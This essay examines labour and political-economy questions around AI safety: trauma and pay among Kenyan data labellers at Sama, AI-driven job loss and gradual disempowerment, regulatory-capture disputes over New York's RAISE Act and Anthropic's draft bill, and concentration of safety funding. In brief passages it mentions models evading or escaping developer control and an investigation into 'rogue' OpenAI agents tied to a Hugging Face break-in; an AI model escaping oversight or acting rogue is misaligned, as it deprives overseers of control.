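Pay at Sama doesn't seem to have risen much. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a data worker she calls Grace, who had been at the firm for more than ten years and trained Meta's AI systems on the night shift. Grace earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about $230) a month before tax. A junior labeller on the OpenAI project had received about $240, including the bonus for explicit content. These figures are only a rough guide, because pay varied between projects and some former Facebook moderators reported earning 60,000 shillings. Sama has said that its staff had living wages, full benefits and on-site counselling, according to TechTrendsKE's *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies* (2026). Grace told Arends that she was wary of the counsellors because they had lunch with senior managers.

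Workers are better organised than they were in 2021. Richard Mathenge, whom TIME later named as one of the OpenAI labellers, made *Data Workers Organizing*, a documentary about the 2023 founding of the African Content Moderators Union. Another group, the Data Labelers Association, wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, told Koebler (2026), in *AI Is African Intelligence*, that he used to annotate pornography for eight hours a day, then work a second job sending sexual messages to strangers as the human behind AI chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder.

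Asia's second job had nothing to do with safety. Even the annotation might have been used either to block pornography or to produce it, and the work would have been equally unpleasant in both cases. Critics are right that some safety methods depend on work like this, but so do many ordinary AI products, and banning outsourced safety labelling would not solve most of the industry's problems.

The new organisations also have little leverage over clients who can leave. In February 2026 a Swedish newspaper reported that annotators had to view intimate footage captured by Meta's camera glasses. Grace told Arends that Meta emptied the workers' task queues that night, and that managers began trying to find out who had talked to the journalists. In April Meta ended its contract with Sama, and Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies. By November the firm was winding up and blaming lawsuits, according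 to a letter to its creditors reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026).

Companies can also use a model to do the rating. In 2022 Anthropic described a method called constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers using a written list of principles, and its choices replace human judgements about which answer is less harmful. This spares people from reading the worst material, but somebody still has to write the principles and check the model's judgements. A model trained on earlier human labels may also repeat the labellers' mistakes.

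Human data work is still a substantial industry. Arends cites a March 2026 count by the Dutch research centre SOMO of almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling, and a forecast that the market will grow from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $10.2 billion in 2034. If AI ratings eventually replace most of these workers, they will escape the distressing material but lose their wages, as some of the OpenAI labellers did in 2022.

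### Who has to act

Whether the harm to labellers counts as a safety failure depends on the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition includes harm from developing AI as well as from using it, so it covers a labeller with post-traumatic stress. The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition covers only malicious misuse and malfunction, so it excludes a labeller harmed by reading about torture all week, because the filter is working as its makers intended.

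If the workers' accounts are true, they describe an employment failure, but the parties disagree about who is responsible. According to Arends, Meta said that Sama was the employer, while Sama said it had complied with Kenyan law. Kenyan officials want outsourcing firms to invest and have celebrated a $10 million pledge tied to 2,000 jobs. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, told Arends that technology companies obey labour law where governments take it seriously, but that in Kenya "there's nothing to follow".

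In June 2023 Kenya's employment court made an interim ruling that Meta was the "principal" employer of the Facebook moderators it had hired through outsourcing firms. As DW's *Kenya* explains, the moderators used Meta's technology and had to meet its performance targets. The court ordered Meta to provide them with medical and psychological care. In 2024 Meta lost its appeal against facing trial in Kenya, as ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reported. In April 2026 the employment court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). Another ruling lets outsourced workers join unions and benefit from collective agreements, according to Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*.

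These victories have come slowly. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre notes that in February 2026 the employment court postponed a ruling in a separate case against Meta and Sama. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November a Kenyan group, the Oversight Lab, was still calling for compensation for data workers. Sama's liquidation makes the client's liability more important, because workers who win against Sama may have to share its remaining assets with other creditors.

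The 2023 ruling concerned people who removed Facebook posts, so it might not protect every labeller. Grace's position was similar to the moderators' because she used Meta's software and Meta tracked her productivity. OpenAI says it set no targets for the people who labelled its text, so a court might treat OpenAI differently from Meta. Activists are also pressuring parent companies in the countries where those companies are based. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported that a French union and two Kenyan organisations served formal notice on the French company Teleperformance in September 2026 over conditions at its Kenyan subsidiary.

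If the harm is also a safety failure, the researchers who order the labels have to act too. They decide how many passages they need, how long the passages are and whether software could screen out the worst ones first, and a Kenyan court can't make those decisions for an experiment in San Francisco. Researchers could also publish their labellers' pay and working conditions next to the filter's accuracy, so that other researchers could see how the labellers were treated.

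Even people who care only about the filter have a reason to improve working conditions. A tired person with two minutes to label a long passage will probably make some mistakes, and the filter learns from those too. One Sama worker asked OpenAI how to label a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous, and the documents Perrigo saw record no answer. Perrigo didn't measure how many errors reached the filter, but quotas like these were a poor way to teach it difficult distinctions.

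I think the answer is both. A smoke alarm factory that poisons its workers has failed as an employer, however many lives the alarms save. But if the engineers chose a poisonous material when a safer one would have worked, they share the blame.

### The case for putting jobs on the safety agenda

Sanchaita Hazra, Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder and Tuhin Chakrabarty write about a much larger group of workers. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, a 2025 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, they argue that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the loss of people's agency and economic dignity at work.

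Part of their argument concerns how households plan. According to the life-cycle hypothesis, people save during their careers so that they can keep a similar standard of living in retirement. Suppose a woman expects to earn $45,000 a year for 40 years and then to live for another 20. Ignoring interest, tax and pensions, she can spend $30,000 a year for the rest of her life. If AI unexpectedly ends her career after 20 years, she will have saved $300,000 for her remaining 40 years, which is $7,500 a year. If she had known from the start, she could have spent $15,000 a year throughout.

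Part of the harm comes from unpredictability, and it can begin before anyone loses a job. Hazra and colleagues expect workers who fear automation to save more as a precaution and plan around their current income. They call this a result of technical debt, a programmers' term for quick fixes that cause expensive problems later. AI companies rush to release their models, and workers bear the consequences.

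They also expect the gains from AI to go to the wrong people. AI increases the supply of skills such as writing and programming, which lowers their price, while investors, who live off capital, lose nothing. They compare AI firms to what the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call "extractive" institutions, which concentrate wealth and power, rather than "inclusive" ones, which let most people take part in the economy.

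The critics' best figures on displacement come from freelancing. After ChatGPT's release, weekly job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% compared with posts for manual work, and image-generating AI led to a 17% fall in posts for image creation. This is good evidence that some freelancers lost customers, but they may have found other work. The models were far weaker than those of 2026, so the effect could be larger now.

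By May 2026, companies were already cutting jobs as they adopted AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers*, although Sam Altman had joined those who consider predictions of a "jobs apocalypse" overblown. Layoffs at a company that uses AI don't measure how many jobs AI has replaced. Sama's redundancies in April, for instance, followed the end of a contract, though they might look like a case of AI replacing workers.

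### Rent-seeking and royalties

Hazra and colleagues also accuse AI firms of rent-seeking, which means making money by bending rules in one's favour rather than by producing something people want. A taxi company does this when it lobbies to limit the number of taxis. Hazra and colleagues point to AI firms' lobbying, patents and monopolies over training data, and to governments that favour certain firms with subsidies and security contracts.

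Critics object particularly to how firms obtain training data. A company that wanted permission to use every book would have to find and negotiate with an enormous number of authors. If it expects a lawsuit to cost less, it has a reason to go ahead without permission. Books3, a collection that companies used for training, contained 191,000 pirated books. AI firms reply that training is fair use, an exception in American copyright law, because the finished model doesn't reproduce the books word for word.

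The accusation of rent-seeking fits lobbying better than it fits Books3. A company that copies a book illegally is breaking the law, and persuading politicians to change the law would be closer to rent-seeking. Hazra and colleagues mention a British proposal to let firms train on published work unless its owner opts out, but they offer little evidence of how much AI firms earn through political influence rather than by selling useful products.

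To help displaced workers, they want governments to expand unemployment insurance, build stronger safety nets and pay for retraining. They also want unions to negotiate over AI, as the Writers Guild of America has done for scriptwriters. They don't recommend slowing AI development, because they think it would move elsewhere.

They propose collective licensing for writers and artists, in which one organisation negotiates for many owners and shares out the money. One way to share it is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each person the average amount they add across every order in which the group could form. Suppose a model trained on Ann's books alone would earn $60, on Ben's alone $20 and on both $100. If Ann comes first, she adds $60 and Ben adds $40. If Ben comes first, he adds $20 and Ann adds $80. Ann's average is $70 and Ben's is $30, which add up to the full $100.

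Ten authors' books can be combined in 1,024 ways, and in principle each combination needs its own trained model, so any real scheme would have to rely on estimates. The payments might also be small. If a company set aside $100 million for the books in Books3, each book would earn about $520. Hazra and colleagues consider even the one-time fee of $2,500 that HarperCollins offered its authors unfair. Royalties would pay authors for work they have already done, but they wouldn't replace a career or help a call-centre worker whose job disappears.

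### Whether this is a job for safety researchers

Some economists expect the labour market to adjust, as it did after the Industrial Revolution. Machines put artisans out of work, but new industries then created jobs nobody had imagined. Hazra and colleagues set out this serious objection but hardly answer it. The prospect of adjustment is less reassuring for a 50-year-old who needs a job before the new industries arrive.

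Labour economists already study these effects, and Hazra and colleagues rely on their work. They cite an estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. An expert in interpretability has no special knowledge of unemployment insurance. Safety researchers who took up the subject without learning the economics might repeat work that others have done better.

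Safety researchers could help with parts of the response to job losses. They test what new models can do, often before release, and economists could use those results to see which kinds of work might be displaced next. Royalties for training data would depend on tracing a model's answers back to that data, which is also a technical problem. Designing unemployment benefits is better left to people who know how benefits work. Putting jobs on the safety agenda could therefore mean funding economists and giving them early access to models, rather than asking engineers to retrain.

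### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives safety researchers a stronger reason to care about job loss. The paper argues that it could lead to an existential catastrophe even if no AI seizes power, because people's influence over society depends partly on society's need for their labour.

People steer economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also serve people because they can't run without human participation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60% of American GDP has gone to workers for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Someone in a rich country can easily buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas have a reason to supply it, and because customers earn money from their own work.

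If AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, wages shrink and businesses have less reason to provide what former workers want. A strike achieves little when the employer can manage without the strikers. A government that collects its taxes from AI companies rather than from workers has less reason to give those workers a say.

Kulveit and colleagues also answer the economists who expect new jobs to appear. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complicated ones. AI could eventually compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work, including new kinds. A firm that kept people in charge would then lose business to firms that didn't. Governments could intervene, but AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Young people might also stop training for jobs they expected AI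 to take, which would make employers turn to AI sooner.

The argument has a milder and a more extreme form. An economy might produce 100 units, of which 60 go to wages. If AI increases output to 1,000 units and the wage share falls to 10%, workers receive 100 units. They are richer than before but control a much smaller part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and think people could keep their standard of living through investments or government payments. If the wage share fell to 2%, workers would receive only 20 units and be poorer than before in a much richer economy. In the extreme form, absolute disempowerment, AI systems also compete with people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

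Losing a job doesn't always mean losing influence. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians are careful not to upset them. A defender of Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, and that nobody has seen a democracy in which hardly anyone's labour is needed. Both points are true, but the second also means that Kulveit and colleagues are extrapolating far beyond anything people have experienced.

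It also matters who owns the AI. If shareholders receive the profits, power moves from workers to shareholders, but humanity as a whole doesn't lose it. This shift is what most labour critics fear. Kulveit and colleagues accept that danger but add that owners might gradually hand their own decisions to AI, because no person could follow the work quickly enough to supervise it. I find this less convincing than the claim that workers would lose leverage, since owners would have strong reasons to keep some way of taking back control.

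*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios more generally for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress if angry voters restricted AI, or if businesses cut their investment because too few people could afford their products. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that people would lose the power to resist before they became desperate enough to use it.

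If Kulveit and colleagues are right, much current safety research would miss the problem, because people could lose control of the economy even if every model followed its owner's instructions perfectly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps how AI catastrophes might unfold, also treats the displacement of workers as a step towards gradual loss of control. It concludes that much of the remedy lies in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. The problem might not show up in ordinary economic statistics either, because output and living standards could rise throughout relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence directly, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preserving it.

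### The OpenAI Foundation's programme

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, now funds work on AI's economic effects, but not as part of safety. In March 2026 it pledged to spend at least $1 billion (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, 2026). OpenAI said the Foundation would spend the money over the following year, and listed "jobs and economic impact" separately from "AI resilience", its heading for helping society cope with AI's risks. In May the Foundation committed an initial $250 million to the economic programme (Allwork.Space, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Arm Pledges $250 Million To Help Workers*, 2026).

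Part of the money will pay for better measurement and forecasting of AI's effect on jobs, and part will support people who lose work soon. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Foundation commits initial $250M to grants and partnerships* (2026) mentions retraining trials, help with job searches and wage-loss insurance, which tops up the income of people who have to take lower-paid jobs. These measures are close to what Hazra and colleagues recommended, so the subject was funded without anyone first having to agree that it belongs to AI safety.

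The $250 million is a large sum for research but a small one for the problem, roughly $1.50 for each of the about 170 million people in the American labour force. It could pay for trials of wage-loss insurance in a few places, but only governments could afford to offer it to everyone. The Foundation also controls a company that profits when employers replace staff with its models. It has promised independent measurement, and outsiders can better judge that independence if researchers can publish unfavourable findings about OpenAI without asking permission.

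The programme's longer-term work is on sharing the gains from AI. Lourdesamy (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation Launches US$250M Effort to Prepare Workers for AI Disruption*, reports that the programme will study moving taxes from labour to capital, and public investment funds like those of Norway and Alaska. Such a fund could replace some of the income that people lose with their jobs. It would do less to address the loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues, because people living on its payments would depend on a government that no longer needed their work.

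## Whether safety rules strengthen the largest companies

Governments can limit the power of AI companies well before anyone depends on payments from a public fund, and some American states have started with safety laws. Critics on the left and the right suspect that these laws help the largest companies more than they help the public. Those on the left often draw on political economy, the study of how wealth and political power affect each other.

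### How "safe AI" can narrow the debate

In November 2023 Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, said governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to vulnerable groups as well as to humanity. That is close to the wide definition of safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023), who directs policy at the research organisation Data & Society, called it smart politics but warned that once everyone agrees to talk about safety, officials tend to answer complaints with standards, audits and reporting requirements. Chen argues that this lets them avoid asking why AI companies are allowed to collect so much data, or why workers have so little power over the systems that manage them.

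Suppose a warehouse uses AI to time every pause its workers take. An auditor could check that the software measures pauses accurately and treats Black and white workers alike. Even if the warehouse passed, its workers would still be under constant surveillance that they had no say in. A union contract or a legal limit on monitoring could change that.

Chen bases his warning on *The First Civil Right*, a book by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. She describes how the Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by promising a "right to safety and security", which it defined as freedom from "lawless violence". This definition made violence by officials who followed the rules look legitimate. Reformers ended up debating how fairly the state searched, arrested and imprisoned people, while the police bureaucracy and the prisons grew.

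One precedent can't show that AI policy will go the same way, and Black Americans did need protection from mobs. Audits also don't have to replace stronger measures. A union negotiating over monitoring software, for example, would be in a better position with an auditor's report. Chen accepts that AI should be safe and praises the people who reduce bias and protect privacy, but he objects to grouping every other concern under safety.

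The journalist Garrison Lovely blames the profit motive for the race to build advanced AI, and sums up the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity". A firm that replaces its staff with AI keeps the savings, while the rest of society bears most of the risk of a catastrophe. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and firms usually do too little to reduce it unless a government makes them.

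One reader objected that the Soviet Union wasn't capitalist, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons and handled dangerous technology no more safely than capitalist countries, as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and the Chernobyl disaster showed. The Chinese state also promotes AI for its own reasons. Lovely replied that governments have to worry about stability and popular support, so they have less reason than firms to rush towards AI that replaces workers. That is plausible for automation but less so for weapons, where fear of a rival country can drive a race without any profit. But even if profit is only one cause of the race, companies competing for profit will care a great deal about the rules.

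### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The usual argument about AI is that safety rules carry fixed costs, such as lawyers, testers and auditors, which depend little on a company's size, so large companies can bear them more easily. If compliance costs $10 million a year, for example, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends half. Critics conclude that large companies promote fear of AI and seek rules that smaller rivals can't afford.

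In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". He held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

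Most people in this dispute had a stake in its outcome. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys". Gizmodo similarly pointed out that Sacks had made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies.

Chen refers to critics on the left who say that people warning of extinction are distracting the public from their own business stake in the spread of AI. Sacks and these critics agree that the warnings serve the companies, but Sacks wants fewer rules, while Chen wants policy to deal with data collection and worker power as well.

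Both versions treat warnings of catastrophe as a kind of marketing. A company that says its model could help hackers shut down a power grid is also telling customers that the model is very good with computers. Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 could have worked this way. But *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the model's cyber capabilities as unprecedented, and says the announcement preceded a remarkable shift among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing such risks. Official attention has also hurt Anthropic, because in June the government made it withdraw its most advanced models for almost three weeks.

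A company that only wanted to sell software could have praised the model's programming skill and not mentioned the hacking. Marketing may be part of why companies describe their models so dramatically, but a warning that attracts investors can still be true.

### Who falls under New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is a good test of the claim about fixed costs. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or begins to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a large technology company can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its model into a small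 subsidiary.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers. The table shows how this applies to three hypothetical companies.

| Company | Duties under the Act | Maximum fine for breaking them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's model | None | None |
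| A start-up with $20 million in revenue that trains its own frontier model | Publish a short report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk | None |
| A frontier developer with $10 billion in revenue | All of the above, plus publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, report to the state on risks from internal use, register, and pay a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

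The second start-up's report on a new model would cover little more than its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and might take an employee an afternoon to write. A company that had just passed $500 million in revenue would have to do much more, but even if compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be at most 2% of its revenue. The capture argument is therefore weak against this law, because the expensive duties fall on companies that can afford them.

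An earlier version of the bill in the New York State Senate defined a large developer partly by whether it had spent more than $100 million on computing. A company with a billion dollars from investors, a huge model and no revenue could have counted as large under that test, but it doesn't under the revenue test. Exempting such a company makes little sense as a way to protect the public, since a model is no less dangerous because its maker has no customers. But if the largest companies were using the law to burden well-funded newcomers, they would want it to cover such a company.

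A more convincing complaint is that the Act lets companies set much of their own standard. The legislature noted in its findings that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The Act now requires each large developer to write and follow one, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own. A company that promises less is therefore less likely to be fined. The framework must also explain how the company uses "industry consensus best practices", which the biggest companies influence most. New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), but the unit can do little if a company makes a vague promise and keeps it.

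The Act also supports part of Chen's warning. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a weapon, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or a model evading control. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected 10,000 Black applicants would fall outside this definition, though the Act does not change the applicants' rights under other laws.

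Companies have to report critical incidents to a state office, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2028 the office will give state leaders an annual summary that leaves out the companies' names. Secrecy may make sense when a report explains how to get past a model's safeguards, but it also spares companies embarrassment.

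### Approval before release

The capture argument is stronger against a law that requires a regulator's approval before a company can release a model. New York requires only registration, and no official there decides whether a model is safe enough to sell. Small companies often don't have enough money to wait for approval. Suppose a start-up has $20 million in the bank and spends $2 million a month. It would spend $12 million during a six-month review, before its first sale, while an established company could keep selling its previous model.

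Exempting small companies from an approval requirement would also make less sense, because approval is meant to stop dangerous models, and a company with little revenue could build one. A regulator with too few experts of its own might borrow tests and staff from the largest developers, who would then help set the standard for their competitors.

Even so, a rule that favours large companies can be worth having. Certifying an airliner is so expensive that few firms can enter the business, but few people would want to fly in an uncertified one. A government could reduce the disadvantage to start-ups by paying for safety reviews itself and setting a deadline for decisions.

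### What companies have lobbied for

The largest companies have mostly opposed the strictest bills, which they would probably support if they saw strict rules as a way to hold back start-ups. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that weakened the version legislators had passed. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, writes that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment lowered the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The maximum for each later violation fell from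 $30 million to $3 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation dropped from 2% of annual revenue to 0.2%.

Neither account identifies the companies responsible. In a Chinese-language article, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！*, 張 (2026) writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the bill for a year, then supported it once it was law. 張 gives no source, so the claim needs better evidence.

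Much of the argument in Congress is about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, and to require independent tests of the most powerful models (The American Bazaar, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state AI laws and give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

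In October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report from the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate bill on hold. It is unclear from the headline whether Anthropic wanted a stricter or looser bill, so it is weak evidence on whether the company is trying to capture regulation.

Companies and their investors also spend on elections. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was giving $20 million to Public First, a group backing congressional candidates who favour safety rules. Another group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million during the year to elect supporters of lighter regulation. Its backers include Marc Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The figures show that people with a large stake in AI were prepared to spend heavily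 against stricter rules. They are not totals for each side, because one is a single company's donation and the other is a group's whole planned budget.

Anthropic's donation is the best evidence for Sacks's view, because the company was paying to get more regulation. But Sacks also needs to show that the rules Anthropic wanted would hurt start-ups, and a law like New York's mostly exempts them.

### Anthropic's draft bill

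On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates attacked the bill as too weak, although Anthropic had campaigned for strong rules.

Under the draft, independent evaluators would assess AI companies and their models for catastrophic risk. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department, but *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) notes that they could certify themselves, without a licence or any official standard. A company that wanted a clean report could hire the most lenient evaluator, and Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

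The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which wouldn't have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order to block the model might harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft didn't require the court to consider how allowing the model might harm the public.

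The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that child-safety and civil-rights laws would survive. Advocates considered the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. As introduced, that bill would also have overridden state laws such as New York's, but a later revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Anthropic's draft went further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It also gave the Commerce Department no power to update the standards, so Congress would have to pass another law each time they fell behind the technology.

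Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on AI systems that carry out AI research. But he concluded that the draft read as if Anthropic's business interests had won out over its concern for safety.

Anthropic's spokesperson initially described the proposals as "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz quotes his reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said that the power to halt a model was substantial and that courts should guard it against abuse, but that the bar for using it couldn't be so high that nobody ever did.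 He also pointed out that the risk thresholds came from California law.

Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse, because an improvised government decision had already forced it to withdraw models. Mowshowitz takes that danger seriously but thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He also notes that the government's only source of information from inside the company would probably be an evaluator the company had chosen.

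In December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone further than intended after some congressional offices asked for it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). His account makes the draft weaker evidence of a deliberate strategy by the company's leaders, but the draft is still good evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists were prepared to give Congress.

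### Capture by strict rules and by weak ones

Companies can capture regulation through strict rules that their rivals can't afford to follow, as Sacks suspects, or through weak ones. A weak law costs the largest companies little and lets legislators tell voters that they have dealt with the problem. It is especially valuable to the companies if it also overrides stronger laws.

The record of 2025 and 2026 fits regulatory capture through weak rules much better than capture through strict rules that crush start-ups. New York cut its fines by 90% after industry pressure, and a group backed by AI investors planned a $125 million campaign for lighter regulation. Anthropic's draft is hard to explain as an attempt to crush start-ups, because it proposes cheap, unlicensed evaluators and makes it difficult to block a model, which would help small developers too.

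Lobbying for weaker rules is not always capture. A company can honestly believe that a $30 million fine is excessive or that officials will misuse their powers, and legislators may agree on the merits. The record also can't show what the largest companies would do if a strict approval law became inevitable. They might try to shape it against newcomers, as Sacks and Andreessen fear.

Exempting companies with little revenue, as New York does, reduces the danger from strict rules but not from weak ones. Licensed evaluators and a regulator that can update its standards would help more with weak rules, as would leaving states free to pass stricter laws than Congress. In July 2026 Bullock called another proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state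 laws.

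## Who pays for safety research

Much of the money for independent checks on AI companies comes from a few very rich donors. Redwood Research's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood depends on donations, including a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of the money Coefficient gives away comes from the fortune Dustin Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook.

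Some critics say that donors like Moskovitz decide what safety researchers study. Others say that the donors have a financial interest in the companies those researchers examine.

### Thirteen funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the field's thirteen main charitable funders and what they give. Manifund is one of them, and runs a website where donors choose projects in public. The table shows the bulletin's figures on 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars.

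| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors in several countries | Not listed | 100 |
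| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, with Moskovitz joining in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| Six smaller funders | Various | 32 | 93 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient gave $409 million of the $566 million in 2025, or 72%. If the 2026 forecasts are right, its giving will more than double, but its share will fall to 54% (1,000 ÷ 1,852) because other funders' giving will grow faster. Counting by donor makes the field look slightly more concentrated. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and Lightcone's launch plan included about $5 million from him, which would bring the share linked to him to about 56%. Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation together account for about two-thirds of the expected 2026 total.

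Coefficient's 2025 figure combines its fund for AI ($324 million) with its fund for global catastrophic risks in general ($85 million). Counting only the AI fund lowers its share to 67%. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field would make its share 69%. The 2025 column also omits Astralis, which distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Even with these adjustments, Coefficient supplied about two-thirds of the money or more.

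The 2026 figures are much less certain. Coefficient's $1 billion is a planned allocation for catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. Its public database showed only $287 million for the year so far. Manifund found three large grants missing from the database: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood over two years, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* confirms the grant for Tsimerman's institute and adds that staff approved it 12 days after their first conversation. With all three grants, the total is about $527 million. If Coefficient made no more grants in 2026 and everyone else met their forecasts, its share would be 38%.

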